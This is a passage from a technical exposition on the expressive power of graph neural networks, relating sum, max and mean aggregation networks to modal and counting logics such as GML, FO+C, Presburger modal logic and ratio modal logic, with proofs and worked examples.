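In the form σ(xC + yA + b), the matrix C has a 1 in positions (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 4) and (3, 4), A has a 1 in position (2, 3), and b is (0, 0, −1, −1). All other entries of C and A are 0.

Suppose v has the label p and three neighbours, each labelled q and with no other neighbours. Let w be a node like v but without the label p. At both nodes y₂ = 3, so the third position becomes σ(2) = 1.

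| | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

The network accepts v and rejects w. With plain ReLU in place of σ, the third position at w would be 2 and the fourth would be 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, so the network would wrongly accept w. ReLU networks can still evaluate the formula if their combination functions have an extra internal layer, because σ(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

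### Why a first-order formula can count only so far

For the second half, take an AC network with L layers and a first-order formula φ that defines the same property. The network gives the same answer at any two nodes that have the same colour after L rounds of colour refinement, so φ has the same truth value at both. This bounds the depth of the GML formula we want, but not its counts. Colour refinement compares exact numbers of neighbours, however large, whereas a single GML formula contains only finitely many numbers.

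Compactness would give the missing bound if infinite graphs were allowed. Suppose no GML formula is equivalent to φ. Then for every bound on depth and counts, there are two nodes that satisfy the same GML formulas within the bound, but only one of them satisfies φ. By compactness, there are then two nodes that differ on φ but satisfy exactly the same GML formulas. However, these two nodes may lie in infinite graphs, and the assumption about the network covers only finite ones.

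On finite graphs, the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game takes the place of compactness. It runs for k rounds on two graphs, each with one marked node. In each round, Spoiler picks any node of either graph, whether or not it neighbours an earlier one, and Duplicator picks a node of the other graph in response. Duplicator wins if the marked and picked nodes of the two graphs correspond in their labels, edges and equalities. If Duplicator has a winning strategy, the two marked nodes satisfy the same first-order formulas of quantifier depth at most k, meaning formulas with at most k nested quantifiers.

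The game becomes easy to analyse on trees. For a node v of a graph G, we form the tree of all walks of length at most L that start at v and never go straight back along the edge just used. Edges are undirected, so each inner node of the tree already has its parent as a neighbour, and a walk that turned back would add a second copy of the parent. The root has the same colour as v after L rounds, so φ has the same truth value at the root and at v.

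Let k be the quantifier depth of φ. Two trees are similar if their roots have the same labels and, for every similarity class, the two roots have either the same number of child subtrees in that class or at least k each. This defines similarity by induction on the height of the trees.

Duplicator wins the k-round game on two similar trees with their roots marked. When Spoiler first picks a node in a subtree below one root, Duplicator chooses an unused similar subtree below the other root. One is always available because Spoiler has entered fewer than k subtrees before this move. Duplicator then answers every later move in either subtree with a move in the other, following her strategy for the smaller trees.

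Hence φ has the same truth value at the roots of similar trees. Trees of height at most L fall into finitely many similarity classes, and the GML formulas of depth at most L with counts up to k + 1 determine the class of v's tree. The extra 1 is for the parent, which a modal formula counts along with the node's children. So φ is equivalent to a disjunction of finitely many characteristic formulas from the previous section, with cap k + 1.

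Otto's theorem assumes only that φ has the same truth value at nodes whose colours agree in every round, without fixing a number of rounds in advance. The game also gives a bound on the number of rounds. Adding separate components to G doesn't change the colour of v, so one can add k spare copies of G and of the part of G close to v. Whenever Spoiler picks a node far from all earlier ones, Duplicator answers in an unused copy, so φ depends only on the nodes within distance (3ᵏ − 1)/2 of v. One can also replace G by a finite graph with the same colours in which no cycle is short enough to lie within that distance. The part of the graph within that distance of v is then a tree, and the earlier argument applies.

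### Quantifying over sets of nodes

Monadic second-order logic adds quantifiers over sets of nodes to first-order logic. It can define reachability, for example, because x can reach a red node exactly when every set that contains x and all neighbours of its members also contains a red node. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* notes that the second half of the theorem also holds for this larger logic, so any property that is both computed by an AC network and defined by a monadic second-order formula is in GML. Reachability is not a counterexample, because no AC network computes it.

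The extension works because a formula with set quantifiers can still count only up to a finite threshold on trees of bounded height. In the game for monadic second-order logic, Spoiler may also pick a set of nodes. This amounts to adding a new label, which splits each class of subtrees into at most some number N of new classes. Suppose that Duplicator needs the sizes of the new classes to agree up to a threshold t for the rest of the game. It is enough for both trees to have at least N · t subtrees in the old class, because at least one new class on Spoiler's side then has t or more members. Duplicator copies the sizes of the other new classes, capping them at t, and puts all her remaining subtrees into the class that corresponds to this large one. The threshold grows with every set quantifier but remains finite for any fixed formula.

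### Majorities and even numbers

A single ReLU layer can compute "more p-neighbours than q-neighbours", the property from the first section that no first-order formula defines. The game shows why a formula of quantifier depth k can't define it. Suppose one node has k neighbours labelled p and k labelled q, another has k + 1 labelled p and k labelled q, and none of the neighbours has further neighbours. The two trees are similar, but only the second node has the property. The argument also rules out monadic second-order formulas if k is replaced by a larger threshold.

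"An even number of neighbours" fails to be first-order for the same reason, but here ReLU networks fail too, as *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* states. One can see this by running such a network on a star, a centre with n unlabelled leaves attached. All leaves have the same vector at every layer. Once n is large enough, every entry in the vectors of the centre and the leaves is a polynomial in n, by induction on the layers:

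- Summing over the leaves multiplies a polynomial by n.
- Weighted sums of polynomials are polynomials.
- A polynomial in n eventually keeps the same sign or is always 0, so ReLU eventually either leaves it unchanged or replaces it by 0.

The final value at the centre is therefore also a polynomial in n for large n. Once n is large enough, the network either accepts the centre of every star or rejects all of them, whereas the correct answer alternates as n increases.

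With a different combination function, a single layer is enough. Since cos(πn) is 1 if n is even and −1 if n is odd, a network that computes cos(πn) from a node's number of neighbours n and accepts positive values will accept exactly the nodes with an even number of neighbours.

The cosine is continuous, and *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* proves that sum networks with continuous combination functions can compute every node classifier that an AC network can compute. These are the classifiers that are invariant under some fixed number of rounds of colour refinement.

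Prime numbers give a short proof that a sum over neighbours can determine the multiset of their colours. Barceló and colleagues encode the multiset as a product of primes, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Each colour gets its own prime p and is represented by log p. If a node has two neighbours with prime 2 and one with prime 5, it receives log 2 + log 2 + log 5 = log 20. Since 20 factorises only as 2 · 2 · 5, the multiset can be recovered from the sum.

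The possible sums are logarithms of whole numbers, and only finitely many lie below any bound. A continuous function can therefore take any prescribed values at these points. In particular, it can map each sum to the logarithm of the prime for the node's next colour. After an initial layer that replaces the label vectors with logarithms, the network can carry out colour refinement exactly, and its last layer can output any yes-or-no function of the final colour.

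### First-order logic with counting

For networks that use ReLU and rational weights, first-order logic with counting, FO+C, is a much tighter upper bound than invariance under colour refinement. Its formulas have two kinds of variables. Node variables range over the nodes, and number variables over the whole numbers from 0. A counting term such as #y.(E(x, y) ∧ p(y)) gives the number of nodes y that satisfy a formula. Terms may also count pairs or longer tuples, including tuples with number variables as long as a term bounds each of these variables. The constant ord stands for the number of nodes, and one can add, multiply and compare terms. Both examples are easy to express:

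- More p-neighbours than q-neighbours: #y.(E(x, y) ∧ q(y)) < #y.(E(x, y) ∧ p(y)).
- An even number of neighbours: ∃(i < ord). 2 · i = #y.E(x, y).

Counting terms can express the whole computation of such a network. The initial labels are zeros and ones, so all values in a given layer are fractions with a common denominator that doesn't depend on the graph. The terms therefore only need to represent the numerators, and each numerator can be written as a difference P − N of two nonnegative terms. Multiplying by a fixed weight and adding a bias are then ordinary arithmetic.

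For ReLU, the term

#(i < P).(N ≤ i)

counts the numbers from N to P − 1, so its value is max(0, P − N). If P = 5 and N = 3, it counts 3 and 4 and gives 2. To sum a term θ over the neighbours of x, one counts pairs of a neighbour y and a number below θ(y):

#(y, i < B).(E(x, y) ∧ i < θ(y)).

The bound B can be a polynomial in ord, because values in a network with a fixed number of layers grow at most polynomially in ord. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives a formula for the whole network.

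Grohe's theorem from the first section is sharper because it covers all piecewise linear activation functions and needs only the guarded fragment of FO+C, which has two node variables and quantifies only over neighbours of the current node. His proof also handles real-valued inputs, for which the formula approximates the arithmetic. These networks cannot express "an even number of neighbours", since the polynomial argument applies to every piecewise linear activation function, but the guarded fragment can if one bounds i by the number of neighbours plus 1 instead of ord. For networks that read unique node identifiers, the corresponding upper bound is an order-invariant form of FO+C.

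Grohe's results can also be stated in terms of circuits. A single network with rational weights and piecewise linear activations computes only queries in uniform TC⁰. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1. Adding, multiplying and sorting numbers are all in TC⁰. "Uniform" means that one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input sizes.

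For families with one network per graph size, the corresponding bound is non-uniform TC⁰, in which the circuits for different sizes need not be related. These networks may have arbitrary real weights, and their activation functions may include the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the hyperbolic tangent. Grohe approximates them by networks with rational weights and piecewise linear activations. The total weight, defined as the number of computation units plus the absolute values of all parameters, must grow at most polynomially.

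TC⁰ is only an upper bound for AC networks, because a small circuit can detect triangles by checking every triple of nodes, whereas no AC network can detect them.

### Modal logic with linear inequalities

An exact match is possible for activation functions that level off on both sides. An eventually constant function has one fixed value below some point and one fixed value above another. Examples are truncated ReLU and the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. Barceló, Geerts and colleagues (2025), in *A Logical View of GNN-Style Computation and the Role of Activation Functions*, describe a logic that Benedikt and colleagues introduced for such networks in 2024. It extends modal logic with formulas of the form

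λ₁ · #y[E(x, y) ∧ φ₁(y)] + … + λ_m · #y[E(x, y) ∧ φ_m(y)] ≥ δ,

where the λ_i and δ are rational numbers and the φ_i are formulas of the same logic. Other comparison signs are also possible. The expressions in front are Presburger quantifiers, after Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition on the whole numbers. "More p-neighbours than q-neighbours" becomes #p − #q ≥ 1 in abbreviated form, and ◇≥3 p becomes #p ≥ 3.

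On graphs with finitely many labels, this Presburger modal logic defines the same node classifiers as AC networks whose layers have the form σ(xC + yA + b), with rational weights and truncated ReLU as σ. The translation from formulas to networks first multiplies each inequality by a common denominator to make all its numbers integers. The inequality s ≥ δ then becomes σ(s − δ + 1), which is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. This generalises the rule for ◇≥c φ in the construction for GML.

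For the converse, the argument from finitely many vectors works again, although the sums are now unbounded. The numbers to which σ applies are multiples of some fixed fraction 1/d. Only finitely many of these multiples lie between the two points outside which σ is constant, so each layer outputs finitely many different vectors over all graphs. One can then write a formula for each vector, layer by layer. Take a layer that computes σ((s − t)/2), where s and t are the numbers of p-neighbours and q-neighbours:

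| Output | Formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | #p − #q ≤ 0 |
| 1/2 | #p − #q = 1 |
| 1 | #p − #q ≥ 2 |

Benedikt and colleagues used the match to derive procedures for deciding questions about a network's behaviour on all graphs, such as whether it accepts at least one node in some graph. The procedure for this question translates the network into a formula and tests whether the formula is satisfiable. For a formula of depth L, it is enough to look for a tree of height at most L. A node and its parent have only finitely many possible combinations of true and false subformulas, and the procedure works up from the leaves to determine which of them can occur. Each test uses a system of linear inequalities whose unknowns are the numbers of children of each kind, and an algorithm can decide whether such a system has a solution in whole numbers.

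For example, no node satisfies both #p − #q ≥ 1 and #q − 2 · #p ≥ 0, because adding the two inequalities gives −#p ≥ 1, and a count cannot be negative. The method also decides whether two networks ever disagree, since "the first accepts and the second rejects" can be written as a formula of the logic.

Benedikt and colleagues showed that a ReLU network can compute a property that no formula of their logic defines. The property is "as many green as blue nodes two steps away", counting each node once for every walk of length two that reaches it. A pigeonhole argument explains why no formula defines it.

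Let T(m, n) be the tree whose root has two children, one with m green leaves and the other with n blue leaves. Suppose that a network with truncated ReLU accepts the root exactly when m = n. Each layer has only finitely many possible vectors, so there are two different numbers m and m′ for which corresponding nodes of T(m, m) and T(m′, m′) have the same vectors at every layer. In T(m, m′), the nodes on the green side then have the same vectors as in T(m, m), those on the blue side have the same vectors as in T(m′, m′), and the root has the same vectors as in both. The network therefore accepts the root of T(m, m′) even though m ≠ m′, which contradicts the assumption.

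### What the choice of activation function changes

Barceló, Geerts and colleagues compare activation functions using MPLang, a small language for the computations of sum networks. An MPLang expression e assigns a real number to each node. Expressions are built from the constant 1 and the labels using a · e for a real number a, e + e′, σ(e), where σ is an activation function, and ◆e, the sum of e over the node's neighbours. An expression classifies a node as positive if its value there is greater than 0. The expressions with a given σ compute the same numerical functions as networks in which each layer applies either σ or the identity function, where an identity layer outputs a weighted sum unchanged. ReLU networks don't need separate identity layers, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

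Without any σ, every expression reduces to a weighted sum of two kinds of numbers: how many walks of a given length start at the node, and how many of those walks end at a node with a given label. Even these linear networks can compute ◆red − ◆blue, which is positive when the node has more red than blue neighbours, a property that first-order logic can't express. However, they can't compute the modal formula ◇red ∧ ◇blue.

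To see why, suppose an unlabelled node has two leaves. The total number of walks doesn't depend on the leaves' colours, and the number ending at red or blue leaves is proportional to the number of leaves of that colour. The expression's value with one red and one blue leaf is therefore the average of its values with two red leaves and with two blue leaves. If that average is positive, the value is also positive for at least one of the same-colour pairs, and the expression gives a wrong answer.

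Linear expressions with rational coefficients allow negation. The values of such an expression e are multiples of a fixed fraction, so subtracting e from a small enough positive constant gives a positive result exactly when e is not positive. With irrational coefficients, even linear expressions may not allow negation. The proof uses r · ◆red − ◆blue, where r is a Liouville number, an irrational number that fractions approximate unusually well. The value of this expression can come so close to 0 that no other expression separates its positive values from the rest.

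Any eventually constant σ restores the Boolean operations as long as its two end values differ. With rational coefficients and finitely many labels, it also makes no difference which of these functions one chooses. Barceló, Geerts and colleagues prove this by replacing σ with a combination of step functions. If the argument x is always a multiple of 1/2, for example, truncated ReLU equals

½ · step(x) + ½ · step(x − ½).

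This correctly maps 0, 1/2 and 1 to themselves. Conversely, we can obtain a step by stretching and shifting the argument of σ so that the part where σ isn't constant falls between two consecutive multiples. A network that mixes truncated ReLU with the sign function is therefore no more expressive than one that uses either of them alone with linear layers.

Linear layers add power. The comparison ◆◆green = ◆◆blue expresses the property of having equally many green and blue nodes two steps away. A linear layer can pass on the unbounded count ◆green, which truncated ReLU would cap.

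For numerical outputs, ReLU can still compute functions that truncated ReLU with linear layers can't. Barceló, Geerts and colleagues prove that no expression with an eventually constant σ computes ReLU(◆red − ◆blue), the number by which the red neighbours exceed the blue ones, or 0 if they don't.

Their proof uses trees with two types of white node. One type has r red and b blue neighbours, the other b red and r blue neighbours, and every red or blue node inside the tree lies between one white node of each type. Red and blue nodes thus have surroundings that stay the same if r and b are exchanged. If some expression computed the excess of red over blue, one could exchange the colours in it and add the two results to obtain |r − b| at the root. (The paper subtracts them, which would give r − b, but the rest of the proof needs the sum.)

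On these trees, an expression with step functions can only combine polynomials in r and b with functions that take finitely many values. A single polynomial in the difference r − b would then have to equal d, up to a constant, on infinitely many pairs with r − b = d > 0, so it must be linear with slope 1. By symmetry of the trees, the same polynomial would also have to equal d, up to a constant, at −d for infinitely many d, which is impossible for a linear function with slope 1.

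The trees have to be arbitrarily deep, because an expression with step functions computes this query on graphs of bounded depth. The example also doesn't separate the two kinds of network as classifiers, because truncated ReLU alone can compute whether the excess is positive. Barceló, Geerts and colleagues leave open whether ReLU networks compute any yes-or-no property that networks with eventually constant activations and linear layers can't.

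### Aggregating over larger patterns

The method of matching a network with a comparison game and a modal logic also works when nodes aggregate over more than their direct neighbours. *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* defines template GNNs, which do this. A template is a small graph with a root, some required edges and possibly some forbidden ones. Each node v aggregates over all embeddings of the template at v. An embedding assigns a different node of the graph to each node of the template so that the root goes to v, every required edge is present and every forbidden edge is absent. If the template is a single edge, the network is an ordinary AC network.

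The matching logic replaces ◇≥k by an operator ⟨T⟩≥k for each template T. The formula ⟨T⟩≥k(φ₁, …, φ_n) is true at v if at least k embeddings send the template's other nodes to nodes that satisfy φ₁, …, φ_n respectively. If T is a triangle, ⟨T⟩≥1(true, true) means "v lies on a triangle", which no AC network can capture. Each triangle through v gives two embeddings, because its other two corners can be swapped, so "v lies on at least two triangles" is ⟨T⟩≥3(true, true).

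For any finite set of templates, this logic exactly captures the template GNNs that count equal contributions only up to a fixed cap. The proof follows the one for AC networks with capped counting, but uses a version of bisimulation that compares embeddings instead of neighbours.

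## Networks that average over neighbours

A sum over neighbours grows with their number, whereas an average depends only on the proportion of neighbours with each vector. Suppose that one node has two neighbours, one labelled p and the other q, and a second node has two neighbours of each kind. The second node's sum is twice as large, but the mean of the label vectors is (1/2, 1/2) at both. A network that averages therefore can't compute "at least two p-neighbours", though it can compute "at least half of the neighbours are p" in one layer by comparing the p-component of the mean with 1/2.

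Averaging is common in practice, for example in GraphSAGE, a widely used GNN design, and PinSAGE, Pinterest's recommender system. One reason, as Lutz points out, is that a random sample of neighbours gives a good estimate of the mean when a node has a very large number of them.

In *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, Schönherr and Lutz (2026) determined which logics match these networks. They use directed graphs, so the neighbours of a node v are the nodes that edges from v point to. If v has no neighbours, the mean is 0.

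### Ratio modal logic

Ratio modal logic (RML) replaces the operator ◇ of modal logic with two operators for each number r from 0 to 1. R≥r φ is true at v if at least a fraction r of v's neighbours satisfy φ, and R>r φ is true if more than a fraction r do. At a node without neighbours, R≥r φ counts as true and R>r φ as false. With this convention, R≥r φ is equivalent to ¬R>(1−r) ¬φ at every node. RML contains ML, since R>0 φ is equivalent to ◇φ. R≥1 φ is equivalent to □φ, which abbreviates ¬◇¬φ and means that all neighbours satisfy φ.

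The formula R≥½ p has no equivalent in GML. Schönherr and Lutz compare a node that has c neighbours with the label p and c without it to a node that has c with it and c + 1 without it. No GML formula with counts of at most c distinguishes the two nodes, but R≥½ p is true only at the first. Since an AC network computes this property, the GML theorem of Barceló and colleagues implies that neither first-order nor monadic second-order logic can define it.

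In the other direction, RML can't express ◇≥2 p. If one node has a single neighbour, labelled p, and another has two such neighbours, all fractions are the same for both nodes.

### An exact match on graphs of bounded size

In the non-uniform setting, where the network and the formula may both depend on a bound n on the number of nodes, mean networks compute exactly the classifiers that RML can define. This result is not restricted to first-order properties.

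The translation from formulas to networks again gives every subformula a position that ends up as 1 or 0. The only new case is R>r φ. Let y be the fraction of neighbours that satisfy φ, and let s be the largest fraction with a denominator of at most n that doesn't exceed r. The network computes

σ(n² · (y − s)),

where σ is truncated ReLU. Two different fractions with denominators up to n differ by at least 1/n². The argument of σ is therefore at least 1 if y > r, and at most 0 otherwise. For n = 5 and r = 1/2, we have s = 1/2, and the next larger fraction is 3/5. It gives 25 · (3/5 − 1/2) = 2.5, which σ turns into 1. The weight n² grows with n, so the construction doesn't produce one network for all graphs.

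Any other continuous, non-polynomial activation function also works. Only finitely many vectors occur on graphs with at most n nodes, so a network that approximates the original closely enough gives the same answers.

This finiteness also makes it possible to translate networks into formulas. A node's next vector depends on its current one and on the fraction of its neighbours that have each possible vector. In RML, the formula R≥f φ ∧ ¬R>f φ expresses that exactly a fraction f of a node's neighbours satisfy φ. The formula for a new vector is a disjunction over all combinations of fractions that produce it, with a separate case for nodes without neighbours.

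On graphs of bounded size, GML can express every ratio by listing the possible numbers of neighbours. In this setting, ML is strictly weaker than RML, which is strictly weaker than GML. Schönherr and Lutz show that max networks match ML and sum networks match GML here, so mean networks are strictly more expressive than max networks and strictly less expressive than sum networks. All of these matches also hold uniformly on graphs with a fixed limit on the number of neighbours per node.

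### Erasing the counts

Without such a bound, one can compare mean networks with a logic only on first-order properties. By the GML theorem, any first-order property that a mean network computes has a GML formula. Schönherr and Lutz prove that the property even has an ML formula, whatever the combination and classification functions are.

The proof replaces every node of a graph G with c copies and joins two copies whenever an edge joined the originals. Every neighbour of a node now occurs c times, so all means stay the same and a mean network classifies each copy the same way as the original.

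Schönherr and Lutz continue with a game between Spoiler and Duplicator, but one can also prove the result directly from the formula. Let φ be a GML formula for the property, c its largest count, and φ′ the ML formula obtained by replacing every ◇≥k in φ with ◇. In the enlarged graph, if one neighbour satisfies a formula then at least c do, so φ and φ′ agree there. Both formulas keep their truth values in G, φ because it agrees with the network and φ′ because ML formulas don't depend on the number of copies. Hence φ and φ′ are equivalent on all graphs.

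For example, the argument turns ◇≥2 p into ◇p. These two formulas aren't equivalent, which confirms that no mean network computes ◇≥2 p.

### Why continuity matters

Whether mean networks can compute every ML formula depends on the functions they may use. If exactly one of n neighbours has the label p, then ◇p is true, but the mean is 1/n, which approaches 0 as n grows. Even for ◇p, storing the truth value as 1 or 0 therefore requires a combination function that maps every 1/n to 1 but maps 0 to 0, and no continuous function does this. The problem doesn't arise with a sum or a maximum, because a single p-neighbour contributes 1.

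The step function maps 0 to 0 and every 1/n to 1, which solves the problem. The network computes R>r φ as step(y − r), and the same network works for graphs of all sizes. Mean networks with step activations and a threshold as the classification function can therefore compute all of RML, which includes ML.

Hauke and Wałęga (2026), in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, use a step function to compute a maximum from a mean. A max network produces only finitely many values. If these values are 2, 5 and 9, one can encode them as (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). For neighbours with the values 2, 5 and 5, the mean of the codes is (1, 2/3, 0). Applying the step function to each position gives (1, 1, 0), the code of the maximum, 5.

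Step functions are poorly suited to practice because training by gradient descent needs functions with useful derivatives. Schönherr and Lutz show that continuous combination functions are also enough for ML, provided that the classification function can be arbitrary. Their network represents "true" by irrational numbers and "false" by rational ones, and it accepts a node if the node's final value is irrational. A mean of rational numbers is rational, so an irrational mean implies that some neighbour satisfies the formula. The encoding must also prevent irrational values from averaging to a rational one.

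Negation must exchange the two kinds of number. No continuous function does this on a whole interval, but the function only has to work on the countably many values that occur over all finite graphs. Schönherr and Lutz derive a suitable function from the proof of Cantor's isomorphism theorem, which matches up countable dense orders. They call the construction very artificial, and it would be useless on a computer that rounds numbers.

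### Continuous functions and a threshold

Most networks in use have continuous combination functions and accept a node when some entry of its final vector passes a threshold. Under these two assumptions, mean networks can no longer express all of ML.

A mean network that accepts values strictly greater than a threshold t cannot compute □q. Suppose one did. A node with c ≥ 1 neighbours, all labelled q and without neighbours of their own, gets the same final value z for every c, and z > t because □q is true there. Adding one unlabelled neighbour makes □q false, but changes the means by an amount that shrinks to 0 as c grows. By continuity, the new final value tends to z, so for large c it still exceeds t and the network wrongly accepts the node.

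A threshold of the form "at least t" rules out ◇p for a similar reason. If the network rejects a node with c unlabelled neighbours, it also rejects the node after the addition of one p-neighbour, once c is large enough. Each kind of threshold can handle the other formula:

- For ◇p, compute the fraction of neighbours with the label p and accept if it is greater than 0.
- For □q, compute minus the fraction of neighbours without the label q and accept if it is at least 0.

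Neither kind of network can express ◇p ∧ □q. A network with a strict threshold misclassifies a node that has one unlabelled neighbour and many neighbours with both labels. A network with a non-strict threshold misclassifies a node that has one neighbour with both labels and many with only q.

Formulas of alternation-free modal logic (AFML) use ∧, ∨, labels, negated labels, and either ◇ or □ but not both. Formulas with ◇ may also contain "there are no neighbours", and formulas with □ may contain "there is a neighbour". Schönherr and Lutz prove that, among first-order properties, mean networks with continuous combination functions and a threshold compute exactly those definable in AFML. The same holds among monadic second-order properties.

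| Aggregation | Logic captured within first-order logic, any combination and classification functions | The same, with continuous combination functions and a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | GML | GML |
| Maximum | ML | ML |
| Mean | ML | AFML |

Schönherr and Lutz consider AFML the more realistic description of mean networks. Continuous networks can compute all of RML if the number of neighbours is bounded, but not otherwise. Even with a bound, they need very large weights on large graphs to detect one neighbour among thousands.

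### From AFML to networks and back

To compute a formula with ◇, a network can represent "false" by 0 and "true" by any number greater than 0 and at most 1. If x and y are the values of two subformulas at a node, the following rules preserve this encoding:

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| negated label | 1 − x, where x is 0 or 1 |
| φ ∨ ψ | σ(x + y) |
| φ ∧ ψ | x − σ(x − y), the smaller of x and y |
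| ◇φ | mean of φ's values at the neighbours |
| no neighbours | 1 minus the mean of the constant 1 |

For example, suppose v has two neighbours, only one of which is labelled p, and that neighbour has four neighbours, one of them labelled q. Then ◇q and p ∧ ◇q both have the value 1/4 at the neighbour labelled p. If p ∧ ◇q has the value 0 at the other neighbour, then ◇(p ∧ ◇q) has the value 1/8 at v, and the network accepts because 1/8 > 0. Negation fails in this encoding because 1 − 1/8 is also positive. The last row of the table works because the mean of the constant 1 is always 1 or 0.

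The negation of a formula with □ is equivalent to a formula with ◇. The network computes the value of the ◇ formula, multiplies it by −1 and accepts if the result is at least 0. Schönherr and Lutz also give a version for the sigmoid, where 1/2 represents "false" and any number between 1/2 and 1 represents "true". They note that replacing ReLU with the sigmoid does reduce the uniform expressive power of sum networks.

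The proof of the converse extends the one-neighbour argument to networks of any depth. Labels lie between 0 and 1, and a mean lies within the range of its inputs. A continuous function maps a closed, bounded range to a bounded one, so all values in the network stay within fixed bounds. If every neighbour occurs often enough, adding a fixed number of new neighbours to every node that already has neighbours changes the final values by an arbitrarily small amount.

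Suppose that a network with a strict threshold computes an ML formula φ that has no equivalent in AFML. For every depth ℓ, there is a node v that satisfies φ and a node v′ that doesn't, such that every ◇-formula of AFML with depth at most ℓ that is true at v is also true at v′. The neighbours of v therefore have counterparts among the neighbours of v′, but v′ may also have other kinds of neighbour. Schönherr and Lutz unravel the graph of v into a tree, copy its nodes many times, and add the missing kinds of neighbour at every level. This hardly changes the value at the root, so the network still accepts it. But the root and v′ now satisfy the same ML formulas of depth at most ℓ. Since this is possible for every ℓ, φ can't be an ML formula, which contradicts the assumption. For a non-strict threshold, the proof uses formulas with □ instead.

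### Outside first-order logic

No known logic exactly captures uniform mean networks. RML doesn't capture continuous mean networks with a threshold. These networks can compute "more p-neighbours than q-neighbours" by subtracting one mean from the other, but RML can't express this because each formula compares fractions with only finitely many fixed numbers. For any formula, there are fractions a > b so close together that swapping which label has fraction a and which has b changes none of the comparisons. Conversely, Schönherr and Lutz show that these networks can't compute the RML formula R>½ R>½ p, "more than half of the neighbours have more than half of their neighbours labelled p".

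If the combination and classification functions are arbitrary, Hauke and Wałęga show without reference to any logic that max networks compute strictly fewer classifiers than mean networks, and mean networks strictly fewer than sum networks. A sum network can simulate a mean network by giving every node an extra entry 1, so that the sum also contains the number of neighbours, and then dividing by that number. Of the two, only the sum network can test whether a node has at least k neighbours. On a complete graph, in which an edge joins every pair of nodes, a mean network computes the same result for k unlabelled nodes as for k + 1, even if it also averages over the whole graph.

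Sum networks whose layers apply ReLU to a weighted sum can't divide by the number of neighbours. Hauke and Wałęga conjecture that such networks can't compute whether the fraction of a neighbour's neighbours labelled p, averaged over all of v's neighbours, exceeds 1/2. Two layers that average are enough to compute this.

Mean networks can recover absolute counts with the help of a marked node. Sälzer, Bergsträßer and Lin (2026), in *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks*, consider inputs in which the node to be classified has a unique mark and an edge to itself. Exactly one of its n neighbours then has the mark, so the mean of the mark over the neighbours is 1/n. The node therefore has at least two neighbours with label p exactly when the mean of p is at least twice the mean of the mark. If all nodes also have the same number of neighbours, mean networks can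 check polynomial constraints on the numbers of neighbours with given labels.

Averaging also affects which if-then rules can explain a network's predictions. For the rule E(x, y) ∧ Red(y) → Flag(x) to be sound, the network must flag x even if only a tiny fraction of its neighbours are red. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) determine exactly which monotonic rules can be sound for mean networks with non-negative weights. They also give a restricted fragment of first-order logic that can explain any prediction of such a network.

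## Networks with a global readout

AC networks can't compute every C2 formula, because some of these formulas depend on nodes arbitrarily far from x. The readout in an ACR network removes this obstacle. With it, the usual combination function becomes

σ(xC + yA + zR + b),

where x is the node's own vector, y the aggregate over its neighbours, z the readout, and R a further matrix of weights. Barceló and colleagues proved that such networks can evaluate every C2 formula with one free variable, using sums for both y and z and truncated ReLU for σ.

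### Evaluating a C2 formula

Take the C2 formula from the first section, "x is red, and some node not adjacent to x has at least two blue neighbours". Let B stand for "has at least two blue neighbours". One layer computes B at every node. In the next layer, the readout counts the nodes with B in the whole graph, and the aggregation counts those adjacent to x. The difference is the number of non-neighbours with B. In the four-node graph with edges ab, ac and cd, red nodes a and d, and blue nodes b and c, only a satisfies B:

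| Node | Nodes with B | Neighbours with B | Difference | Red | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |

The network accepts a as well as d because no node is its own neighbour, so a itself is a node not adjacent to a.

The general construction relies on the fact that two-variable formulas can distinguish only three relations between nodes x and y of an undirected graph: y is x itself, a neighbour of x, or some other node. Any C2 formula with one free variable is therefore equivalent to one built from labels, Boolean connectives and operators of the form "at least k nodes in S satisfy φ", where S is a union of some of these three sets. Lutz, Sattler and Wolter proved this in 2001 for formulas without counting, and Barceló and colleagues observe that the proof extends to counting quantifiers.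 If a condition treats the sets differently, it can be split into cases. For example, "at least two nodes are red neighbours or blue non-neighbours of x" is true if x has two red neighbours, two blue non-neighbours, or one of each.

As in the construction for GML, each subformula has its own position in the vectors. For "at least k nodes in S satisfy φ_j", the network computes σ(s − k + 1), where s is the number of nodes in S that satisfy φ_j:

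| Set S | Value of s |
|---|---|
| x alone | x_j |
| neighbours | y_j |
| x and its neighbours | x_j + y_j |
| all nodes | z_j |
| all nodes except x | z_j − x_j |
| non-neighbours, including x | z_j − y_j |
| non-neighbours, excluding x | z_j − x_j − y_j |

The last two rows subtract one count from another, so they need exact sums. If both counts stopped at a fixed cap, their difference would be 0 whenever both reached it.

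This construction may use a readout in every layer. Barceló and colleagues show that a single readout in the last layer is enough if the other functions can be more complicated. The earlier layers use products of primes to encode each node's unravelling as a whole number. The readout collects these numbers, and the last combination function decodes them and evaluates the formula from the inside out. To count the non-neighbours of x that satisfy a subformula, the function counts all the nodes in the graph that satisfy it and subtracts those that are x or a neighbour of x.

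### Training experiments from 2020

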